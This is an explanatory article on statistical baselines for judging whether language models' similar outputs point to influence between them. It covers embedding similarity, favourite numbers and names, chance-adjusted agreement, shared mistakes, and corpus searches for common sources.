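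The different-idea baseline is also too low to serve as the expected score without influence, because independent writers sometimes choose the same idea. In an invented example, two people who have never met write metaphors for time. Each uses a river in half of their metaphors and something unique in the rest, so both use the river in a quarter of pairs. If those pairs score 0.88 and all others score 0.72, the average is 0.25 × 0.88 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.76, which is above the different-idea baseline of 0.72.

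Schaeffer and colleagues point out a problem in the opposite direction. They measured the baseline on answers written by models, so any style that chatbots share may have raised it and made the remaining effect look too small. They tested this by comparing answers to different prompts. The median was 0.111 when the same model wrote both and 0.109 when different models did, so style alone adds almost nothing across topics. It might still add something within a topic, and they say that only human answers could settle this. (A shared style can also be a clue to a common teacher, but that needs a test designed for it.)

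Schaeffer and colleagues also doubt that cosine similarity measures ideas well enough. They cite a 2021 experiment by Tevet and Berant in which cosine was the best automatic measure of differences in content, but still did worse than human raters. It did even worse on texts where differences in form couldn't help it. Schaeffer and colleagues say the "hivemind" may exist, but that the published evidence doesn't establish it.

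### Eight models among the fifty closest answers

Jiang and colleagues also measured similarity without a threshold. For each request, they pooled all 1,250 answers (25 models × 50), picked the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8 models. If each model's answers were completely distinct from the others', all 50 would come from one model.

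Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the opposite extreme, in which nothing in the answers shows which model wrote them, so the 50 are effectively a random draw. A random draw would leave out any particular model about 12.5% of the time, so it would include 25 × 0.875 ≈ 22 models on average. The observed 8 is closer to 1 than to 22, but neither extreme is realistic to expect. A useful baseline would be the count for 25 writers known to be independent, which nobody has measured.

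The count also depends on both how similar different models' answers are and how much each model repeats itself. If one model writes almost the same answer 50 times, those answers can fill the whole set and bring the count down to 1, even if other models often write something similar.

### The river metaphor

The best-known example in "Artificial Hivemind" is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They saw the clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, which discards much of the information in them. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the shared answers from 43 models in the same way, the two dimensions kept only 18% to 19% of the variation.

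They therefore had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the 2,150 answers from the original project, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. They also collected 750 new answers from 15 mostly newer models, and a river appeared in 80.5% of those. A few models had listed several metaphors. Among the 617 new answers that used only one, 85.1% used the river. So the description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers are still highly concentrated on one idea.

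Time was also a favourable example, because its answers were more similar within each model than those for the eleven other topics Schaeffer and colleagues chose in advance, which included love, silence and food. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, so a model that learned only from human writing might choose it just as often.

Jiang and colleagues found that min-p left most of the similarity in place, and concluded that developers would need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tried five rewordings of the request, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Each rewording made the embeddings more varied in 80% to 92% of comparisons. But with the poet instruction, the effective number of ideas, which weights each idea by how common it is, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance.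 An investigator should therefore collect the baseline with exactly the same prompt, because a few extra words can change the similarity score without clearly changing the ideas.

Jiang and colleagues appear not to have published a separate reply by early October 2026, but the current version of their paper differs from the wording that Schaeffer and colleagues quote. Jiang and colleagues now write that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence", describe two "visually prominent regions" in the plot, and present training as one part of a broader solution. They don't say whether the criticism prompted these changes.

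### Five baselines, from weak to strong

The table ranks baselines by how much they help with a claim of influence. All its cosine similarities use text-embedding-3-small. The first two similarities are medians from Schaeffer and colleagues, and the next two are averages from Davey and colleagues.

| Baseline | Cosine | What a comparison with it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | Whether the answers are about the same subject |
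| Same prompt, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Whether the answers share more than a subject and format |
| Same model, sampled again | 0.857 | How close two models come to being indistinguishable |
| Different people, same prompt | 0.657 | Whether models are more alike than human writers |
| Comparison models with known training | depends on the case | Whether this pair is more alike than models without the suspected exposure |

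A baseline's strength does not depend on its cosine. The human baseline is lower than the baseline for different ideas because the two studies used different prompts and people's answers vary more in length and tone. For the same reason, subtracting one study's baseline from another study's score is meaningless.

Sampling the same model again gives an upper reference point. If model A's answers are as similar to model B's as they are to A's own resampled answers, the score can't distinguish the two models. On the same 390 prompts, Davey and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.657 between two different people, 0.750 between two different models, and 0.857 between repeated samples from one model. The score for different models was a little less than halfway between the other two.

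Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models. Some of the smallest models wrote incoherent text in languages other than English, which lowers similarity without making the answers usefully diverse.

This comparison of different models with people is less secure than the comparison of a single model with people. Davey and colleagues checked the single-model result with three embedding models, with character runs and with shortened answers. For different models, they report results only from text-embedding-3-small and don't correct for length. The human answers also come from OpenAssistant, a public dataset for training chatbots. Some of the models may have learned from them, which would make the dataset a common source.

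### Comparing models with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from separate developers. The tasks were to list unusual uses for an everyday object, build a chain of associations from a starting word, and name ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. They chose these tests because the answers have a fixed structure, so habits of layout and sentence construction affect the scores less. Wenger and Kenett report distances (1 minus cosine similarity), which the table converts back to similarities.

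| Test | Similarity between models | Similarity between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.541 | 0.262 |
| Chain of associations | 0.466 | 0.165 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.335 | 0.181 |

The models were more alike on every test. A raw cosine means little on its own. The models' cosine of 0.541 is high in this study but would be well below the human average in the study by Davey and colleagues, who used another embedding model and longer answers.

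The structure of the answers still explained part of the difference. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses for objects, similarity was 0.292 for models and 0.150 for people, which cut the gap about in half, from 0.279 to 0.142. They attribute part of the remaining gap to shared vocabulary, since the models' answers had many more words in common than people's did.

A system prompt that asked for bold, original answers and promised the model $200 for the highest score reduced the similarity between models to 0.424. A prompt that asked for bland, generic answers also reduced it slightly, to 0.508. Neither brought the models close to the human figure.

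### Getting answers that people wrote

Human answers are hard to collect because online workers may ask a chatbot to write them. Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 people through the survey platform Prolific and removed 12 as suspected bots because they finished in under five minutes or failed attention checks. These checks can't catch a careful person who pastes in a chatbot's answers.

As a further check, they compared their participants with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots were common. The older answers were more varied on the test about uses of objects and less varied on the other two. If many participants had used chatbots, the older answers would probably have been more varied on all three. The older datasets are public, however, so the models may have trained on them.

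Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but decided not to use the submissions as a baseline because they suspected that most came from language models.

Machine-written answers in the human sample make the models look less unusual than they are. In the data from Davey and colleagues, similarity averages 0.657 between two people and 0.750 between two models, a gap of 0.093. If various models had written 40% of the supposedly human answers, 36% of the pairs in that sample would match two people, 16% two models and 48% one of each. If the mixed pairs averaged 0.70, the baseline would be 0.36 × 0.657 + 0.16 × 0.750 + 0.48 × 0.70 ≈ 0.69, and the gap would fall to about 0.06.

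A better collection would have people write under supervision, without access to a chatbot, on unpublished prompts. They should receive the same instructions about length and format as the models. This is expensive, which is probably why studies keep using only a few answers per prompt.

### Comparison models

Even a perfect human baseline can show only that models as a group write more alike than people do. Supporting a claim that model A influenced model B requires a baseline of other models, preferably ones whose training data is known and could not have included A's outputs.

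Suppose A and B have an average similarity of 0.80. A third model, C, learned from much the same web pages, but its developer finished collecting them before A existed. If A and C average 0.79, only 0.01 is left for A's influence on B to explain. If they average 0.72, the remaining 0.08 could come from influence or from newer web pages that A and B both learned from. This comparison can miss A's influence on B if A learned from C's outputs, because that would raise the similarity between A and C.

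The comparison model should also be about as capable as model B. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model translates into a language, the more its repeated answers in that language resemble one another, relative to people's answers. They don't claim that skill causes this similarity, but a weak comparison model could make two strong models look suspiciously close. Tests with short, correct answers have a related problem, which chance-adjusted agreement is meant to correct.

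The score can also be tested on models already known to be related. Wenger and Kenett compared five of Meta's Llama models on the object test and found an average similarity of 0.559, compared with 0.555 for models from separate developers on the same objects. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test had almost no power to detect one that small. On this task, a high embedding score would therefore be poor evidence that two models are related.

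### The same mistake inside models

Researchers who compare models' internal representations have also lacked a baseline. A model represents a word or picture as a list of numbers, one for each artificial neuron in a layer. The numbers in two models don't correspond directly, so researchers check whether the same inputs lie close together in both, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains. For example, "cat" might be nearer to "dog" than to "jellyfish" in each model.

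In 2024 four researchers at MIT proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that AI models converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. One of them, Minyoung Huh, showed Wikipedia pictures to five vision models and gave the captions to 11 language models. The two kinds of model were more similar to each other when they were more capable. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, objected in Quanta Magazine that the pictures and captions contained much the same information by design. Prompts raise a similar problem, because similar inputs can account for similar outputs.

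*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations. Brbić says the team began by asking why two untrained, random models would score above zero (*Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, 2026, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the work took place).

They identify two causes, and both grow with model size. Larger models use more numbers in each layer to represent an input, and with a fixed set of test inputs this raises the score that unrelated representations get by chance. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 20 layers each allow 400 comparisons, while two with 80 layers allow 6,400, so the best match will tend to be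 higher even if the representations are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues measured the chance level by shuffling, so that each picture was paired with the wrong caption, and recalculating the score. They repeated the search for the best layers in every shuffle. They then took a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores would exceed and calculated:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

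Any score below the threshold counts as zero. With an observed score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.27.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With linear CKA, a standard measure that compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure of whether two models agree on each input's ten nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on that measure, because with 1,024 inputs two unrelated models would share only about 1% of their neighbours (10/1,023). They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

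Even the neighbour result depends on the size of the test set. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites work by Koepke and colleagues in which this agreement fell sharply on larger sets of inputs when the number of neighbours stayed fixed, but remained stable when that number grew in proportion to the set.

Shuffling is also a weak baseline. Pairing a picture with the wrong caption is much like comparing two answers to different prompts, so a score above the shuffled level shows that both models respond to the content of their inputs. The correction was needed because the earlier scores lacked even this comparison, but it can't show that one model influenced another.

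### What an excess over the baseline can establish

Davey and colleagues compared all 253 pairs of their 23 models, and in 245 pairs the two models were more alike than two people. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that wrote incoherent text in some languages. Almost any two working models will therefore exceed this human baseline, whether or not one was trained on the other's outputs.

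This makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose every pair with direct influence exceeds the baseline, and 97% of pairs without it do too. The ratio is then 1/0.97 ≈ 1.03, which raises a 10% probability of influence to about 10.3%. The 97% is only a guess based on those 253 pairs, since some of the models may have learned from one another or from the same older chatbot. But an investigator who suspects a particular model still can't identify it as the source from a similarity that nearly every pair shares.

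If models' outputs are more similar to each other than human writers' are, and the difference is carefully measured, that is good evidence of homogeneity, meaning that models give a narrower range of answers than people do. It can't show the cause, because shared sources could produce the same similarity without one model influencing another.

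## Chance agreement on short answers and shared mistakes

Some claims that models are synchronised concern much shorter answers, such as a number, a name or a letter on a multiple-choice test. Two such answers either match or don't, so an investigator needs no similarity score and can calculate how often separate models should match.

### The match rate of two separate models

Suppose model A gives answer x with probability p(x) and model B gives it with probability q(x). If the models answer separately, the probability that both give x is p(x) × q(x). Adding up these products for every possible answer gives the match rate:

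match rate = p(x₁) × q(x₁) + p(x₂) × q(x₂) + …

If two models each pick a number from 1 to 50 with equal probability, they match in 1/50 = 2% of paired runs. If model A instead picks 27 in 80% of runs and model B picks it in 70%, both pick 27 in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of paired runs. They match on another number in at most 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and reach that only if both always have the same second choice. So they match in 56% to 62% of paired runs without any contact while they run.

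Given those preferences, a match between two particular answers is unsurprising, but the similarity between the two distributions still needs explaining. A may have shaped B's preference through training, or both may have learned it from the same text. The match rate would be the same either way, so collecting another thousand matches would only measure the 80% and the 70% more precisely. More matches than the calculated rate predicts, however, could point to contact during the runs.

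B can agree with A more often than with itself simply because A is more predictable, so this pattern is less suspicious than it sounds. If B spreads its other answers thinly, two runs of B match only about 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), which is less often than B matches A.

### Favourite numbers and names

Chatbots favour 27 when asked to pick a number. Ukrainska Pravda's *AI has a favorite number, and it's not 42* reports on a test that asked seven chatbots for a number between 1 and 50. Six answered 27, and xAI's Grok answered 42. *Guess a number*, a page on the site of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows six answers to a similar request, four of them 27. But a single answer from each model can't show whether a model says 27 nearly always or only a third of the time.

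Repeated runs can show how often models would give the same short answer by chance. The writer Ian Leslie reports that the advertising consultancy Springboards asked GPT and Claude 100 times each for a random number between one and ten. GPT answered 7 in 92 runs and Claude in 90. Separate runs of the two models would therefore match at least 82.8% of the time (0.92 × 0.90), compared with 10% if each number were equally likely.

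People also favor 7, but much less strongly. In four psychological studies with 1,770 respondents in total, 28.4% chose 7 when picking a number between 0 and 9. Even if the other answers were evenly spread, two respondents would match about 14% of the time (0.284² + 0.716²/9).

The most precise measurements come from Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. Instead of sampling answers, Ansari calculated the probability that a model would write each number and then stop, using the model's own token probabilities. The study covers 18 families of openly available models, none with more than 8 billion weights. These are the results for four assistants choosing a random number from 1 to 30:

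| Model | Developer | Favourite | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Google | 17 | 0.9996 |
| Qwen3 4B | Alibaba | 17 | 0.980 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15 | 0.997 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Alibaba | 15 | 0.993 |

The two larger models would match 98% of the time and the two smaller ones 99%, but the two Gemma models would match less than 0.1% of the time and the two Qwen models at most about 2%. Someone who treated a matching number as a sign of common origin would therefore wrongly pair each Gemma model with a Qwen model.

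The near-certain matches appear only after post-training. In the base version of Gemma 3 4B, no number had a probability above 6%, so its match rate with any other model could not exceed 6%. In all 15 families Ansari could compare, the finished assistant chose less evenly than the base model. But the assistants' favourites often differed. Ansari tested most assistants with two prompt formats, which gave 33 usable combinations of assistant and format. The favourite number from 1 to 10 was 7 in 28 of these combinations. The most common favourite from 1 to 100 was 42, but it was the favourite in only 13.

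Ansari did not test where these preferences come from. Post-training data may pass on human habits, and Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, also attributes the models' choices to human biases such as an aversion to extreme values. Ansari's results only partly fit this explanation. The assistants almost never chose the first or last number in a range, but they also avoided round numbers, which the human theory that Ansari tested does not predict.

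Models also share broader preferences. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that models preferred the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time and favoured prime numbers 64% to 73% of the time. The preference for primes may really be an avoidance of multiples of 3. Ansari points out that, up to 100, the two produce almost the same pattern once even numbers and multiples of 5 are excluded.

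Some requests produce a wide spread of answers. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7 when asked for a random integer from −10 to 10, but chose almost uniformly when inventing a four-digit PIN. Two models that chose PINs evenly would match on average once in 10,000 pairs. Repeated matches on such a request would need explaining, unlike a match on 27.

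Models repeat character names in fiction much as they repeat numbers, although there are many more names to choose from. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories from 20 models. Without special instructions about names, two characters drawn from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Elara and Elias recurred across models, but the most common names varied. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used Elias most in all four languages tested, while Gemma 3 27B used Tiber most in English and did not use it in Spanish or French.

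A name's popularity among people is a poor guide to how often models will use it. Leo made up 16.6% of the named characters in the French stories but only 0.7% of births in the French registry. Two characters picked at random would both be called Leo 2.8% of the time, more than 500 times the rate calculated from birth records. An investigator who used birth records to set the expected match rate would therefore mistake many chance matches for influence.

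A shared preference can have a specific source. Hamilton and Mimno, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, traced one model's habit of writing about someone named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Adjusting for accuracy

On a test with correct answers, two good models agree often because both are often right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that allows for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

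CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the match rate from above, averaged over all the questions. The expected agreement is the rate for two imaginary models that are as accurate as the real ones but otherwise independent:

expected agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (k − 1)

Here a and b are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The first term covers the cases where both models are right, and the second covers the cases where both are wrong and choose the same one of the k − 1 wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

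For two models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions:

- expected agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.65
- if they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA = (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42

So their accuracy alone would produce most of the 80% agreement. The remaining 15 percentage points are 42% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

An older measure, error consistency, also adjusts for accuracy but records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so two models that always give different wrong answers would get a perfect score. CAPA counts those answers as disagreements. It also uses the models' probabilities where available, so a model that barely prefers an option counts differently from one that is certain.

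Because CAPA uses probabilities, even two copies of the same model can score low. Suppose a model gives 80% to the correct option and 20% to one wrong option on every question. Two copies would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of draws, which gives a CAPA of only about 0.08. An investigator should calculate each model's CAPA with itself before treating a low score as evidence that two models are unrelated.

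A high CAPA can also result from question difficulty alone, because the formula treats every question as equally hard. In the example with 80% agreement, suppose the same questions are difficult for both models, so both are right on 75% of the test and both are wrong on 15%. If they choose at random among the wrong options, they will pick the same one a third of the time, or on 5% of the test. Their total agreement is then 75% + 5% = 80%, and their CAPA is 0.42.

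### How often models make the same mistake

A more direct method is to look only at the questions both models get wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option when both were wrong.

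| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Same wrong answer if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The Helm questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so the chance rate is lower there. Agreement exceeded the chance rate for every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

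Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicted this agreement. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. It was also higher for models of similar size. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in both models' accuracy added about 13.5. Two strong models from rival companies can therefore share more mistakes than two weaker models from the same company. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

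Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 stood out by giving the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They were both wrong on about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,100 questions, so they chose different wrong options only about four times. By comparison, two Llama models, one built on a close relative of the other, agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the Google and Writer models. Ordinary similarity between strong models can't plausibly produce so few differences, but the figure doesn't show whether both names referred to the same model, one company had used the other's weights, or the leaderboard had recorded some answers twice.

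For ordinary pairs, a third is too low a baseline because models choose some wrong options more often than others. If one wrong option accounts for 76% of the errors on a question and the other two account for 12% each, then by the match-rate formula, separate models will agree on 0.76² + 2 × 0.12² ≈ 61% of their shared errors without any influence. That is about the same as the Helm average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may choose wrong options closer to the truth more often, and that neither their measure nor CAPA accounts for this.

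Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. More accurate models make fewer real mistakes, so a larger share of their recorded mistakes comes from errors in the key. This effect might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes, although Kim and colleagues did not measure it.

Using another language model as the answer key can hide shared mistakes, because a model that makes the same mistake as the two under investigation will mark their answers correct. When Goel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to grade answers, it marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, graded with a proper key, the two models scored 41% and 51%.

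### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Scholars who reconstruct ancient texts from handwritten copies use shared errors to work out how the manuscripts are related. If two manuscripts of a poem omit the same line, one scribe may have copied from the other, or both may have copied a lost manuscript that already lacked the line. Shared correct lines are much less informative, because the original had them too. Editors also discount slips that two scribes could easily make independently, such as skipping from one line to another that ends with the same word.

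In this field, a shared error usually shows common ancestry, and direct copying is only one form of it. The same reasoning applies to language models. If a web page gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening and several quiz sites repeat it, two models that learned from those sites may both give the wrong year, just as they would both have given the right one if the sites had published it.

Statistical tests for cheating in exams also allow for innocent matches. They compare the number of identical wrong answers two candidates gave with the number expected if they had worked separately, given how popular each wrong answer was with everyone else. If half the class chose the same wrong option, there is little reason to suspect two neighbours who also chose it.

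An investigator can make the same adjustment with comparison models. Let f be the share of comparison models that give the same wrong answer as A, and suppose that, if there was influence, it would make B repeat A's answer on a fraction c of questions. On the rest, B behaves like the comparison models. The likelihood ratio for one shared mistake is then:

likelihood ratio = (c + (1 − c) × f) / f

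With c = 0.2, the ratio is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.4 = 1.3 for a mistake that 40% of comparison models make, and 20.8 for one that 1% make.

It is hard to establish that a mistake is so rare. If none of 20 comparison models makes it, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%, and the ratio would then be only about 2.2. Comparison models that share sources with one another provide less information than their number suggests. Sampling A and B repeatedly shows whether they make the mistake regularly or each made it once.

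The most telling mistakes are arbitrary, rare and absent from public text. The examples below are invented.

| Shared mistake | Innocent explanation | Strength as evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Both name Sydney as Australia's capital | A common human misconception | Very weak |
| Both give the same wrong year for a minor bridge | A web page with the wrong year | Weak until someone has searched for such a page |
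| Both cite a non-existent novel by "Elara" | A favourite name among models | Weak |
| Both repeatedly cite the same non-existent article, with the same title, volume and page numbers | A shared source that is not public | Much stronger, if comparison models do not cite it |

Details are only arbitrary if models have no shared preference for them. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 most common names from its stories, the models settled on new ones. Gemma 3 27B turned to Hemlock, Ministral 3 14B to Veyra and Qwen 3.6 35B to Zog. This suggests a way to get past obvious favourites such as Elara. Two models that both turned to Zog would deserve more attention than two that both wrote about Elara.

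Even an arbitrary mistake that appears nowhere in public text may come from shared post-training data or a common teacher. A shared mistake also doesn't show which model made it first, so the dates and the channel still matter.

### Agreement without a correct answer

Models also agree on choices that have no correct answer. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) studies which sentences people and models pick as important in web documents. The human choices were 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 documents, made by readers for their own purposes on a public platform. Eighteen models ranked every sentence by importance, and Nakayashiki and Watanabe kept the top fifth.

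The median document had 70 sentences, of which each reader or model contributed 14. Two readers shared about 4.1 of their 14 sentences. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared about 8.7. But people and models both tend to choose sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths, so some of this overlap would occur even if they ignored the content. Nakayashiki and Watanabe estimated that part by repeatedly swapping each chosen sentence for another of similar position and length. They then calculated:

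excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected to be shared) / sentences chosen

For the two models, the expected overlap was about 5.9 sentences, which leaves an excess of 2.8 out of 14, or 0.20. For two readers, the expected overlap was about 3.5 and the excess only 0.6. Averaged over the 90 documents used for this comparison, the results were:

| Comparison | Excess agreement |
|---|---|
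| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two models, median of all 153 pairs | 0.093 |
| Two frontier models, median of 15 pairs | 0.164 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o and itself, second run | 0.101 |
| GPT-5.4 and itself, second run | 0.272 |

Pairs of older, simpler sentence-selection algorithms had almost no excess agreement, so the result doesn't occur with just any two programs doing this task. The models' shared choices also didn't match the readers' choices especially well, and no model agreed with readers clearly more than another reader did.

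The size of the gap is less certain. Readers had often highlighted more sentences than the comparison needed, and the study randomly discarded the extras, whereas each model contributed only its top choices. Treating GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 like the readers cut their lead from 0.163 to 0.082. The models had also received an instruction, while the readers followed their own interests. One of the two researchers also runs the highlighting platform.

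The study can't identify the cause of the agreement. Nakayashiki and Watanabe had planned to include OLMo 3, whose training data is public, but could not get access through a hosting service. All the models they tested have undisclosed training data, so they could not check whether the agreement persists between models trained on different text.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agree about five times as much as two readers do, but most of that excess is common among frontier models, so it is weak evidence that one learned from the other. The median frontier pair has an agreement of 0.164, and Claude Opus 5 agrees even more with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.259. Of the 0.163 by which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 exceed the readers, only 0.039 is specific to that pair.

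## Checking for a common source in the training data

When two models share a passage that comparison models rarely produce, the investigator should look for a text that both could have learned it from. Searching public text takes the least work, so it comes first. Release dates and training cutoffs can then rule out some explanations. Tests of what each model has memorized come last, because they take more work and are harder to interpret.

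### Searching public text

A web search is worth doing, but search engines leave out some results and mostly cover the current web. Developers trained on older copies, so the investigator should also search archived collections. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that counts how often any phrase occurs in four of them (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4), which together hold 5 trillion tokens.

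Infini-gram is fast because it sorts the text in advance. For the text "time is a river and time is a thief", the software lists the nine places where a word begins and sorts them alphabetically by everything that follows. The last two entries both begin "time is a". In a larger text, all the occurrences of a phrase would also sit next to each other, so the software can count them by finding the first and last entries that begin with the phrase. Each step of the search halves the remaining list, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

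Short phrases turn up in almost any large collection of text. Liu and colleagues took ordinary human documents and, at each token, looked for the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in a separate collection of 360 billion tokens. The median run was six tokens long, even after they had removed texts that overlapped heavily with the documents. Long passages are less likely to recur. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that none of 1,000 sequences of 20 tokens from a web collection occurred in a collection of Wikipedia articles. But the Wikipedia collection had only about 100 million words, so a search of trillions of words would probably find a few.

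Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, used infini-gram to search the training corpus of OLMo 2 for problems from MATH-500, a public set of 500 maths problems. Anand took a window of consecutive words from the middle of each problem that was long enough:

| Window | Problems long enough | Found in OLMo 2's corpus | Found in DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 346 | 183 (52.9%) | 8.1% |
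| 25 words | 219 | 77 (35.2%) | 6.8% |

The share of problems found falls by a third with the longer window, perhaps partly because only the longer problems have 25 words to search for. Anand considers a chance match at 25 words very unlikely, so those matches are better evidence that the problem itself is in the corpus. Reporting both window lengths makes sense because a long window can miss a page that quotes only part of a passage.

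The choice of collection mattered even more than the window. Searching only DCLM-baseline, which is general web text, would have missed 85% of the problems that the 15-word window found in OLMo 2's corpus. Most of the matches were in specialised maths data. Similarly, a search of general web pages could easily miss the source of a legal or medical paragraph that two models share.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) goes further by checking a whole answer at once. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that occur word for word in the model's training data. It keeps the runs least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten documents for each. In one example, an OLMo model wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a Tolkien-style story, and the tool found the same words in fan fiction about Hobbits. Liu and colleagues warn against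 treating such a document as the cause of the output. The model may have seen the phrase in many other places.

Exact searches also miss reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on windows of 7 tokens, but fell far behind another search method on windows longer than 15 because each new name broke the match.

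Searching for many small pieces of a passage tolerates small differences better. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cuts a passage into overlapping 50-character pieces, one starting at each word, and calculates the share that occurs in a collection. Changing one word alters only the eight or nine pieces that contain it. The paper calls a passage "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces occur in the collection and "clean" if fewer than 20% do. Its index includes three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025, which are useful for checking newer pages.

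### What an empty search means

OLMo 2's training data is public, so if a passage isn't there, the model didn't learn it word for word from its training text. The training data for GPT, Claude and Gemini isn't public, so finding no match means only that the passage isn't in the collections someone has indexed. The three snapshots that Xu and colleagues indexed, for example, hold about 3% of Common Crawl's text, and no public index covers licensed books or examples that contractors wrote.

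In an invented example, an investigator thinks there is a 70% chance that a shared passage came from a public page. If there is such a page, the indexes have a 40% chance of containing it with the same wording. An empty search lowers the 70% only to 58%:

0.70 × 0.60 / (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30) ≈ 0.58

Finding the passage makes a common source plausible, but doesn't show that either developer used the page. The number of copies is also a poor guide to what a model will write. Fortier and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which the frequency of an image in pretraining text did not by itself predict which metaphor the models would settle on.

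### Checking the dates

If B's training ended before A produced any output, A can't have influenced B through training. Release dates are only a rough guide to this order, because A's outputs may have been available well before its release. Developers often test a model for months and give some customers early access.

A training cutoff is the date of the newest text a developer collected for training. Developers usually state the cutoff for pretraining, so post-training examples may be newer. A page that went online before both models' cutoffs is a good candidate for a common source. If a page appeared after model A did, model A may have written it.

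The investigator can also ask both models about events after their cutoffs. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* to study how models reason about a war. They wrote 42 questions about 11 moments in the first days of the Middle East conflict that escalated in late February 2026, after the tested models' cutoffs. The models received only the news available at each moment. When comparing two models, a one-sentence description of the event is better, because a shared news package would be a common source. Telling models to pretend they don't know about an older event did not reliably work in research that Li and colleagues cite.

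New material sometimes has an older source. According to Anand, the testing site MathArena found that similar versions of several problems from AIME 2025, an American maths contest, had been online before the contest. Likewise, a model may still recognise a familiar game when its names are changed.

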